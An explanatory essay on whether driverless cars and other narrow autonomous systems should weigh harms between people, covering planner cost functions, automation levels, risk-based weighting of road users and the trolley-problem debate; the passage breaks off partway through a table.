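# Should narrow autonomous systems make ethical tradeoffs?

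## The question and the machines it concerns

A narrow autonomous system is a machine that carries out one kind of task in the physical world without moment-to-moment human control. Driverless taxis, delivery robots and inspection drones are examples, and all can injure people. Engineers, philosophers and regulators disagree about how such a machine should respond when every available action puts somebody at risk. Some want it to contain a procedure for choosing between harms. Others want its designers to make that choice unnecessary by having it brake, stop somewhere safe or hand control to a person.

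A driverless taxi is in the middle lane of a busy expressway when its forward sensor fails. If it keeps driving with its remaining sensors, it endangers anyone ahead, such as a motorcyclist it might detect too late. If it stops in its lane, the motorcyclist is safe, but its passengers are in a stationary car in fast traffic and the drivers behind have to avoid it. It can also call a person for help, but it must either keep moving or stop while it waits for an answer.

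The stop in lane happened on a large scale in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 driverless taxis halted because of what police called a "system malfunction", the Associated Press reported. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the technology company Baidu's taxi service. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that they did not pull over to an emergency lane, as such cars generally should, and that some stopped in the fast lane. Some passengers were afraid to get out with traffic passing on either side, according to local accounts in Sky News' *System malfunction causes more than 100 driverless taxis to stop mid-traffic*. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped taxis from behind.

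People who are not on the road can also be at risk. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disrupted Waymo's driverless taxis. Fortune (2025) quoted Shane Gusman, director of the union Teamsters California, as saying that stalled cars "inhibit emergency response when we need it most". Truck drivers' unions oppose driverless trucks and have an interest in the matter, but his point applies to any vehicle that blocks a fire engine.

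### Narrow tasks and physical bodies

A narrow system performs a limited task. A driverless taxi, for example, only drives, and usually only in some places and at some times. Its operating conditions, which standards call the "operational design domain", are the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which engineers designed it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2025) proposed that manufacturers declare these conditions and certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside them. Regulators can narrow the conditions further. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they had repeatedly entered construction zones, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Such a limit keeps a car out of a class of dangerous situations, regardless of how its software would have handled them.

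These machines also act physically, through motors, brakes and steering. A chatbot can decline a request and leave the world as it was, but a moving car cannot. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) gives the stopping time from 100 km/h as three seconds for a passenger car and eight for a loaded tractor-trailer. During those seconds the vehicle is a hazard to somebody, even if its software has already issued the command to stop.

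### One driving decision from sensor to brake

Suppose a driverless car approaches a parked van that blocks part of its lane. A cyclist is riding in the next lane, and another car follows close behind.

Cameras, radar and laser scanners produce raw measurements, which the perception software turns into a list of objects, such as a van, a cyclist and a following car, with their positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The cyclist, for example, may ride straight on or swing out. Goodall's stopping times show why this step matters so much and why it can fail, since nobody can predict the behaviour of nearby road users with certainty over three seconds, let alone eight.

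The predictions go to the planner, the part of the software that compares possible paths and picks one. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into route planning, which finds the way to the destination; behaviour planning, which chooses between actions such as following, yielding and changing lane; and trajectory planning, which works out the exact path for the next moments. The trajectory has to avoid both collisions and the delay that comes from yielding too much, so the planner already has to balance the two.

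Most planners of this modular kind strike the balance with a cost function, a formula that gives each possible path a score, the lowest score winning. The ingredients that *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists include distance, passenger comfort, energy use and the probability of a collision. A compact example appears in *Post-interactive Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), whose planner uses costs for ride comfort, lane adherence and safety. It multiplies each cost by a weight, squares the result and adds up the squares. With *C* for a cost and *w* for its weight, the score is:

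(*w*₁ × *C*comfort)² + (*w*₂ × *C*lane)² + (*w*₃ × *C*safety)²

The weights strongly affect the result. The example below uses invented figures and keeps the weights on comfort and lane adherence at 1, so only the weight on safety changes.

| Path | Comfort cost | Lane cost | Safety cost | Score with safety weight 2 | Score with safety weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard behind the van | 3 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
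| Steer round it, close to the cyclist | 1 | 2 | 2 | 21 | 9 |

The car brakes with the higher weight and passes close to the cyclist with the lower one. The engineer who set the weight may never have thought about cyclists or vans. The choice also depends on whose safety the formula measures. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that planning research has usually treated risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle. By that measure, a close pass can look low-risk because a bicycle does little damage to a car.

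After the planner has chosen between braking and passing the cyclist, control software turns the planned path into movement. In the simulated car in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), one controller recalculates the steering every cycle to keep the car near the planned path while keeping it stable. Another brings the car's speed towards the planned speed, correcting for delay and slope.

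Some developers skip the separate steps and train a single neural network to turn sensor data into a path. Engineers then have no list of weights to read. The balance between comfort and safety still exists, but it comes from the training examples and the training objective the developers set.

### Who has to act when the system cannot

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a person supervises constantly and must be ready to take over, with or without warning. From level 3 up, an automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software together, performs the whole driving task.

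Levels 3 and 4 differ in how the system responds to a serious failure or to the end of its operating conditions. A level 3 system may send a takeover request, which asks a person in the vehicle to drive. A level 4 system has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without relying on anyone. A level 5 system can do this on all the roads a human driver could manage. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules for automated driving that governments adopted in June 2026 make a similar distinction between features that need a person to fall back on and features that do not, and they require the car to stop by itself if that person fails to respond.

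In an earlier edition, SAE International (2016) gave an example of each level. A level 3 system for motorway traffic jams meets a crash scene and asks the person in the car to drive, and that person steers around the crash. A level 4 car in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. These cases are easy because the person responds and the shoulder is free. SAE International's 2018 edition allows for harder ones, noting that some level 3 features can stop the car themselves if there is a clear shoulder beside it, but not otherwise. The levels therefore determine who must act after the expressway taxi's sensor fails, but not whether the car should then expose its passengers or the motorcyclist ahead to danger.

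### Ethical tradeoffs and ethical machines

An ethical tradeoff is a choice that lowers the harm or risk to some people by raising it for others. Braking hard behind the van is an ethical tradeoff because it protects the cyclist and raises the risk to the people in the car behind. Slowing down in fog is not one if it makes everyone safer and only makes the trip longer. Goodall, a transport researcher, similarly holds that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, including crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room. A choice can meet this definition even if nobody is certain to be hurt, so ethical tradeoffs cover much more than trolley cases, which are imagined choices between two actions with known outcomes, each of which harms someone.

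A machine can take part in a tradeoff without containing anything that resembles moral reasoning. The philosopher James Moor gave the standard vocabulary for this. Moor (2006), in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, asked what should count as machine ethics, and Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, restated the resulting scheme in 2009 with examples:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
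- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are the devices that warn pilots when the ground is near, and cash machines that check the funds in an account and limit daily withdrawals.
- An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes such machines as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics".

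Moor's fourth kind, the full ethical agent, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as an adult human does. The dispute over cars does not depend on building such an agent.

A car that always brakes fully when something blocks its path is an implicit ethical agent. Planners are harder to classify. The one with three costs has a safety term, but nothing in it compares one person's risk with another's, so it too looks implicit. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains driving software with a cost function that counts the risk to every road user and adds a penalty when some people bear much more of it than others, then compares this "ethical" mode with a "selfish" one. Such a function is an explicit ethical procedure, meaning a written rule or formula in the machine that weighs harms or duties to different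 people. This is still much less than Moor requires of a machine, because the function applies one fixed idea of fairness everywhere and cannot revise it when it fits a situation badly.

Moor thought that robot builders should aim for explicit agents, and that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". The roboticist Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, calls the step from impact agents to implicit ones relatively small and the step to explicit ones very much bigger. Moor thought computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to building explicit agents, but that a machine without it might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. This is some encouragement for narrow systems. Moor also cautioned that people might have good reason not to let a robot make an ethical decision even if it were competent to do so.

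### Four answers and two questions

There are four proposals for what the taxi with the failed sensor, and vehicles in similar situations, should do. The first is an explicit ethical procedure, in which the car estimates the risk to its passengers, the motorcyclist and the drivers behind, then takes the path its formula ranks best. Supporters like that this uses all available information and that outsiders can inspect and criticise a written formula. The second is a default response, a fixed action such as full braking that the car takes without comparing who would be harmed. This is fast, predictable and easy to test. The third is to manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition, on a shoulder if the car can reach one. Its supporters argue that a stopped vehicle usually does less harm than a moving one. The fourth is to return control to a person, who can understand unusual situations and answer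 for the decision. A single vehicle can combine several of these.

Whether an ethical tradeoff takes place depends on the road as much as on the software, so the proposals cannot be sorted into one that makes such tradeoffs and three that avoid them. A taxi that stops on an empty shoulder may shift risk to nobody, but if it follows the same instruction in the middle lane, it shifts risk to its passengers and to the drivers behind.

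The other question is who makes the tradeoff. Goodall writes that "the vehicle (or the programmer in advance)" must decide how much risk to accept, and the distinction matters. If a car always brakes fully, its designers have accepted a risk to following drivers wherever it operates, without knowing who those drivers will be. With an explicit procedure, the designers choose the weights, and the machine applies them to positions and speeds that nobody foresaw. After a takeover, the person in the seat makes the choice, if there is time.

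Lawmakers can also settle part of it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets technical requirements for driverless vehicles, prohibits them from weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and from ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. A carmaker that follows these rules builds in an ethical decision made by lawmakers rather than by its engineers or software. Someone can therefore accept that machines in traffic will always shift some risk between people and still object to letting the machines work out who should bear it.

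## How ordinary driving distributes risk

A driverless car can shift risk between people even when its sensors work and its lane is clear. Higher speed saves its passengers time but makes a collision deadlier for a pedestrian. A short following distance fits more cars onto the road but leaves less room to stop if the car in front brakes. A car that moves left to give a cyclist space comes closer to whatever is on its left. No crash is imminent in any of these cases, but the car's speed and position still affect who bears the risk, and a moving car always has both. This is the strongest argument that designers cannot eliminate ethical tradeoffs through better engineering.

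In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) used ordinary driving to widen a debate that had concentrated on trolley cases. Few drivers can remember making a life-or-death decision at the wheel. But a driver who steers around a jaywalker, putting herself in slight danger, has accepted a risk for someone to whom she owed no legal duty. She probably did so by instinct, whereas an automated car does it because of software that engineers may have written years earlier. Every car with that software behaves the same way, so a small imbalance in risk becomes a difference in the number of crashes.

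### Putting numbers on risk

Goodall proposes treating these choices as risk management, which planners already apply to hazards such as radiation and flooding. Risk here means the badness of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected loss of one life. A car can similarly add up the risks of each available action and compare the totals.

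Goodall's example comes from a Google patent of 2015. A car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view, but the move has dangers of its own, which the patent lists with sample figures:

| Possible bad outcome | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
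| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses its present view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Goodall warns that Google may never have used these magnitudes, but they show how much judgement such a table contains. In the table, hitting a pedestrian is 20 times as bad as being hit by the truck and 2,000 times as bad as spoiling a right turn. The spoiled turn adds 50 to the total and the four collisions together add 6.5, because the spoiled turn is certain and the collisions are unlikely.

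Public policy already sets some of the exchange rates. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30, which makes one death equivalent to about 700,000 hours of delay. Goodall adds that such values suit small risks spread over many people. People don't use them to decide whether to rescue trapped miners, and a car's formula might need to give a life much more weight as death becomes more likely.

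Goodall sees two main advantages in this approach. After a crash, investigators can trace the calculation and engineers can adjust it. The approach also always recommends some action, whereas strict rules may conflict and cause a car to stop on a fast road. Strict rules can also produce reckless behaviour. A car with an absolute instruction to avoid other vehicles might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a collision, when braking would have led to a mild one.

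### Thirty centimetres beside a cyclist

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide passes through a 4.2-metre gap between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left. In the centre, it has 1.2 metres on each side. The table below uses invented figures for a billion such passes, based on the assumptions that the chance of contact doubles with every 30 cm of lost space, that one in ten collisions with the cyclist kills the cyclist, and that one in a hundred collisions with the lorry kills somebody in the car.

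| Position of the car | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with lorry | Cyclist deaths | Car passenger deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm towards the cyclist | 80 | 20 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Centre | 40 | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 30 cm towards the lorry | 20 | 80 | 2 | 0.8 |

Moving from the centre towards the lorry halves the cyclist's risk and doubles the passengers'. Total deaths fall from 4.4 to 2.8, although total collisions rise from 80 to 100.

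The passengers might object to the extra risk. One answer is that they chose the journey and benefit from it, while the cyclist gets nothing from it. Goodall takes this argument from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who asks whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had a say in it, and whether the decision-maker gains from exposing them.

These questions become more awkward when a small car replaces the cyclist. Another Google patent, from 2014, describes a vehicle between a large truck and a small car that moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm overall. Goodall points out that over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody would have consulted either group. Following distance could have the same effect. If automated cars keep further back from vehicles that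 do unusual damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy, they may hit small, cheap cars more often, and poorer people may own most of those. Goodall concludes that the designers of such spacing owe the public a moral justification for it, but not that the spacing is wrong.

### From a single pass to a whole fleet

No cyclist could detect a difference of a few deaths in a billion passes, which shows up only when someone counts deaths across a fleet. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) call this the statistical trolley problem. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One automated driving program would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, while another would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both reduce total deaths from 100 to 20. The first cuts deaths in each group by at least three quarters, but 79 of the 80 people the second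 saves are passengers.

A bull bar, the metal frame that some owners fit to the front of a vehicle, has the same kind of effect without any software. It protects the vehicle but makes an impact worse for a pedestrian. The owner has not decided to kill anyone, and most bull bars never hit a person, but if enough vehicles carry them, pedestrians make up a larger share of the dead. A regulator can object to that share without knowing who the victims will be. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan address this comparison to the engineers of autonomous cars in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*.

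Scale also changes the moral importance of driving style. One motorist who takes left turns a little too boldly makes hardly any difference to a country's road deaths, but if a company's software does it, all its cars do it at every junction. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car turning left has to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic. Accepting a short gap endangers oncoming drivers and anyone crossing the side road, while waiting for a very long one builds up a queue, and impatient drivers behind may try to get round the car. A human driver judges the gap by feel, but engineers have to give a planner a number of seconds, or training examples that imply one. Examples from human drivers may also contain bias, because researchers have found that drivers yield to pedestrians differently according to race and age.

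### Approaching a crossing

Speed near a pedestrian crossing allows a fuller calculation, because researchers have measured how the risk of death rises with impact speed. Older research exaggerated that risk, since its samples contained too many severe crashes. Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, credit a large random sample of German crashes, and weights that correct for the remaining bias, with showing that the true risks are substantially lower. Their curve for adults hit by the front of a passenger car, with *v* as the impact speed in km/h, is:

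risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090*v*))

This gives about 8.3% at 50 km/h, 3.6% at 40 and 1.5% at 30.

Suppose that parked vans hide the pavement beside a crossing, and that once in every million passes somebody steps out too late for a car at 50 km/h to stop. A fleet that makes a billion such passes will face this 1,000 times. The car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for a dry road. If the person appears 4 metres ahead, the car hits them before its brakes take effect. If the person appears 12 metres ahead, braking helps a great deal.

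| Approach speed | Impact speed, person 4 m ahead | Deaths per billion passes | Impact speed, person 12 m ahead | Deaths per billion passes | Time to cover 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 83 | 40 km/h | 35 | 3.6 s |
| 40 km/h | 40 km/h | 36 | 21 km/h | 6 | 4.5 s |
| 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 15 | no collision | 0 | 6.0 s |

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds 2.4 seconds per pass, or about 670,000 hours over the billion passes if each car carries one person. At the American values, that delay is worth slightly less than one life, while slowing down saves 68 lives if people appear at 4 metres or 35 if they appear at 12. The lives saved far outweigh the delay in both cases, but this result depends on the chance that someone steps out. If people appear at 4 metres, the delay and the lives saved balance when someone steps out about once in 70 million passes. Where it is rarer still,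 the same reasoning favours 50 km/h, a choice that weighs the life of the rare pedestrian who does step out against the time saved.

The result also depends on which injuries count. In the United States, the AAA Foundation estimated from crashes in the 1990s that a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death reaches 25% at 23 mph (37 km/h) and 50% at 31 mph (50 km/h). A formula that counts only deaths leaves out most of the serious harm. Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment, reports that if society accepts a 10% risk of serious injury, the safe speed where cars meet pedestrians is 25 km/h, which is below all three speeds in the table. An engineer cannot determine from crash data whether 10% is the right figure.

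Drivers behind the car may not expect it to slow for an apparently empty crossing. If one slowdown in two million ends in a rear-end collision, the billion passes produce 500 collisions. Most would be minor, and few people would give up 68 lives to prevent them. Slowing down is still an ethical tradeoff, even where it is plainly right, because the pedestrians benefit while the passengers lose time and the people behind face a new risk.

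### How a German sample placed the car

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the public wants cars simply to avoid collisions. In December 2021 they surveyed 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and federal state. Each participant saw one of 29 traffic situations in which a self-driving car travelled between two other road users, and used a 99-step slider to move the car left or right. The overall chance of a collision, shown by red bars on the screen, was lowest in the middle position and grew exponentially towards either side. Participants were to assume that any collision would be very unlikely but would kill everyone involved.

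When the cars on either side each carried one person, participants placed the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers were unequal, they moved it closer to the car with fewer people, accepting more collisions overall in return for a lower chance of the worse one. The shift was modest. With an empty self-driving car, going from one-against-one to five-against-one led participants to move it about nine of the roughly 50 positions between the middle and the edge. Most people seem to have wanted a compromise between avoiding collisions and protecting the larger group.

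Participants who had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car moved it away from the middle by about as much as the others did, even though this raised their own chance of dying. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl checked whether people had understood this risk. They asked 51 participants to place the car where their own collision risk was lowest, and the average answer was the exact middle. In a separate question, 92% of all follow-up participants identified the middle as safest.

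Survey respondents gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant. The difference was marginal when one person was on each side, and it cannot reflect the cyclist's greater vulnerability, because every collision in the survey killed everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a cyclist may deserve a bonus for imposing less risk on others.

The evidence that people depart from pure collision avoidance is fairly good but has some weak points. Krügel and Uhl (2022) reported in a preprint of the study that more than half of the 4,104 initial participants failed at least one of two comprehension questions. Those who remained may reason about risk more carefully than the average German. The departure was also less clear when the fuller car was on the right. With an empty self-driving car and one person on the left, the shift away from the middle was not statistically significant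 for two, three or five people on the right. Krügel and Uhl suspect a habit from German motorways, where drivers form an emergency corridor beside the far-left lane. Participants also had nothing at stake when they moved the slider, so Krügel and Uhl propose repeating the study with participants losing money whenever "their" car crashes.

### Why minimising collisions is also a weighting

Software that only minimises collisions still weighs some people's safety against others', even if its engineers did not intend it to. It treats scraping a lorry as exactly as bad as knocking down a cyclist, which favours the car's passengers. In the cyclist example, it would keep the car in the centre, with 80 collisions and 4.4 deaths, although moving 30 cm towards the lorry would reduce the deaths to 2.8.

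The same rule gives an even stranger result at the crossing. If people step out 4 metres ahead, the car hits all 1,000 of them at any of the three speeds, so slowing to 30 km/h prevents no collisions with pedestrians and adds 500 from behind. A car programmed only to minimise collisions would therefore stay at 50 km/h, and 68 more people would die than at 30 km/h. Few engineers would accept this, and in practice they would count severity too. That requires an ethical judgement about how to compare a death with a broken leg or a damaged bumper.

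A good scale also doesn't settle how to share the harm. The two programs that Awad and colleagues compare cause the same total number of deaths, and someone still has to choose between them. An apparently neutral measure such as expected legal costs would be worse. American courts base damages for a death partly on the victim's lost income, so a company that minimised its payouts would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

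A better defence of counting collisions equally is that a car often cannot estimate how badly a collision would injure someone, and a simple rule is easier to test and easier for other road users to predict. Many improvements also involve no tradeoff. Better sensors can reduce the risk to the cyclist, the passengers and the lorry driver at once, and a company might reasonably work on those first. These are good reasons for choosing equal weights in some situations, but a car that uses equal weights is still weighing one person's risk against another's. The reasons are weakest where the difference in harm is large and obvious, as it is between hitting a cyclist and hitting a lorry.

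### Choosing the weights and applying them

The car's designers choose the weights in advance, so applying them does not necessarily mean that the car makes ethical decisions. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, points out that these designers, unlike a human driver in an emergency, cannot plead lack of time. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, likewise finds it absurd to give a car a moral obligation not to kill, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. On this view, a car that passes a cyclist at 1.5 metres is applying its designers' decision, much as a traffic light does.

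The comparison with a traffic light works less well for cars that learn. Engineers reward such a car for good outcomes over many practice runs, and it develops its own way of reaching them. Roff acknowledges that the car will then act far from its developers, in situations they did not foresee, so their responsibility for its behaviour is indirect at most. But the developers still chose the rewards. If the car passes cyclists too closely because the rewards favoured speed, the cause is that choice rather than a judgement the car made about cyclists, and the remedy is for the developers to change the rewards.

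Bonnefon and colleagues classify a car that only tries to avoid crashes as an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. They argue that such a car cannot choose between different kinds of harm once every path is likely to hurt someone. In ordinary traffic, though, the car settles that choice whenever it passes a cyclist, because its position determines how much risk the cyclist and the passengers each bear. It needs no explicit ethical procedure to do this, since a fixed passing distance distributes risk between them, as would a distance calculated each time from estimates of each person's danger.

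Ordinary driving is therefore a strong reason for somebody to examine the weights, but a much weaker reason for the car to compare people's risks as it drives. A company can set a passing distance, count who is hurt and change the distance in all its cars, which nobody can do with millions of human drivers. If the company finds that 19 of the 20 people its cars have killed were cyclists and doesn't change the software, it has accepted that share of deaths, whatever its planner was designed to minimise.

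## Trolley cases as a guide to design

By counting deaths, a company can learn how its cars distribute harm, but not which distribution would be right. Many philosophers and psychologists have looked to trolley cases for help. Critics reply that designers should ignore these cases because real crashes are nothing like them.

People who disagree about trolley cases often have different uses for them in mind. A philosopher can use a case to test a moral principle, by checking whether the principle gives an acceptable answer when nothing else interferes. An engineer could instead use it to specify what a car does whenever it meets that situation, but a case that works well as a test may work badly as a specification.

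### The tram driver and the transplant surgeon

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) introduced the runaway tram, whose driver can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot thought it clear that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compared this driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Framing the man would also exchange one life for five, but the idea appals most people.

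Foot also compared two medical cases. Doctors may withhold a scarce drug from one patient who needs all of it in order to save five who each need a fifth, but they may not kill somebody to obtain "spare parts" for other patients. Later writers turned the second example into the transplant case, in which a surgeon can save five patients by killing one person and distributing the organs. They usually compare it with the tram driver case.

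The comparison between the driver and the surgeon is meant to show that the number of deaths is not all that matters. If it were, both should kill one person to save five. Anyone who approves of the driver and condemns the surgeon has to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

One candidate is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists use. It separates harm that a person intends, as an end or as a means, from harm that the person only foresees. The driver does not need the man on the track to die, and if the man survived by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver's plan would still succeed. The judge's plan, however, requires the innocent man's death. Foot once found this distinction convincing but gave it up because of examples such as a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas. Making it will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient,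 who cannot be moved. That patient's death would be only a side effect, but making the gas still seems wrong.

Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people, which she called a negative duty, is generally stricter than the positive duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody on either track and should injure as few as possible. The surgeon would injure one person to help five others.

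As Hölzer (2025) recounts in *Enter Technico*, Judith Jarvis Thomson then complicated the case by replacing the driver with a bystander next to a switch. A bystander who does nothing injures nobody, so by Foot's reasoning the bystander should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought turning the tram was permissible. Pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the tram, however, seemed wrong. The puzzle of explaining this difference became known as the trolley problem. In 2008 Thomson abandoned the view that the bystander may turn the tram, so even the best-known verdicts in this literature are open to revision.

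### How the tram became a car

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces the comparison between trolley cases and self-driving vehicles back to 1996, when the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its makers had to program it either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if it hit pedestrians on the way, or never to do so. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen suggested that driverless trains might face trolley cases. By 2015 Patrick Lin was arguing that autonomous vehicles might bring the trolley problem into the real world, and newspapers had taken up the idea. Bonnefon and his colleagues saw the same resemblance and later built the Moral Machine, a large online survey about trolley-like crashes.

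*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) gives a typical example. A heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. All five will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian.

The most thorough defence of the comparison is by Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Keeling lists four conditions that make a situation a trolley case:

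- The vehicle must choose one of two actions.
- It knows what the consequences of each action will be.
- Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two affected parties.
- No action satisfies the interests of all of them.

The truck example meets these conditions only if the car knows how the truck will move and who will survive. Keeling answers four objections to using such cases, but in doing so gives up much of what their early supporters wanted.

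### Whether such crashes will happen

The simplest complaint is that trolley cases are too rare to matter. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, criticises trolley cases but rejects this argument. With enough driving, rare situations do occur, and the car's software will respond to them whether or not anyone planned the response.

Himmelreich's own objection is that a trolley case requires two conditions that rarely occur together: a crash must be unavoidable, and the car must still have enough control to choose its victim. A failure serious enough to make a crash unavoidable may well disable the systems that would make the choice. If the car is working normally and a pedestrian steps in front of it, the outcome depends on its speed. At low speed it may have time to choose between the pedestrian and a wall, but hitting the wall will probably only injure its passengers, so the harms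 are unequal and the choice is much easier. At a speed at which the wall would kill the passengers, the car may be unable to steer usefully. Himmelreich offers this as a worry because it depends on engineering facts that philosophers cannot settle. Davnall argues from the physics of braking that a car in such a situation should not swerve at all.

Keeling replies that trolley cases would be relevant even if no car ever met one. Critics who infer irrelevance are assuming that designers can learn only from situations that will occur, and physics provides a counterexample. The ideal gas law is:

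*PV* = *nRT*

The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well. Keeling argues that an idealised crash can similarly show how one property of an action affects whether the action is permissible, and that this property may also be present in messier crashes.

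Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If a self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the rider but deflect the skid and save the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, and that requiring it to kill the rider would be too demanding. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. The difference between doing harm and allowing it therefore seems to matter in driving cases as well as in hospital cases.

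Keeling aims this argument at Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote in 2019 that a driver's "main safety goal" is to avoid harm. They may have meant less than Keeling supposes, because a main safety goal can coexist with other moral limits. But the motorcyclist example is still a good reason for a programmer to hesitate before adopting the tempting rule "minimise total deaths".

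Keeling is right that unreal cases can be relevant. The comparison with gases gives less support to any particular verdict, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, but nobody can check a moral judgement this way. People who say that the car may brake might partly doubt that ramming a motorcycle would save the crowd, even though in the example it would. Himmelreich similarly doubts that people judge well in very unfamiliar situations. One response is to make the situations more familiar, as *Goodness behind a wheel* does by studying moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations.

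The distinction between doing and allowing also applies to fewer crashes than the example suggests. A car heading for five pedestrians is like Foot's tram driver, since it will injure people whichever way it goes. The distinction matters mainly when the danger comes from something other than the car, such as a skidding motorcycle or an oncoming truck.

### Risk and blame

Nyholm and Smids object that real crashes involve risk and responsibility, which trolley cases leave out. In their example, a car must either hit a truck, endangering its five passengers, or swerve and endanger one pedestrian. The car cannot be sure of the truck's weight because it doesn't know the load. The truck driver might steer back, or brake half a second before impact. The passengers' chances depend on their health and whether they are wearing seat belts. The pedestrian might jump out of the way. Many people who would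 refuse to kill the pedestrian to save five others might accept a 1% chance of doing so. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes.

Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car should choose the action with the highest expected utility:

*cr*(*ω*₁) × *u*(*x*₁) + *cr*(*ω*₂) × *u*(*x*₂) + … + *cr*(*ω*ₙ) × *u*(*x*ₙ)

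Each *ω* is a way the world might turn out, such as one in which the truck returns to its lane. *cr*(*ω*) is the car's confidence that the world will turn out that way, *x* is the outcome the action would then have, and *u*(*x*) is the moral value of that outcome. Sensors, prediction software and crash research can supply the confidence. Trolley cases bear only on *u*, by helping to show what counts as a loss. A description of an outcome can include how it came about, so *u* can treat killing somebody as worse than letting somebody die. Keeling argues that designers cannot calculate expected utility until they have decided what utility is.

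In a simplified version of the truck example, nobody is hurt if the car brakes and the truck returns to its lane. If the car brakes and the truck keeps coming, all five passengers die. If the car swerves, it kills the pedestrian. Suppose each passenger's death counts as a loss of 1, and the pedestrian's death counts as more because the car would be doing the killing.

| Loss assigned to killing the pedestrian | Chance that the truck keeps coming, above which swerving has the lower expected loss |
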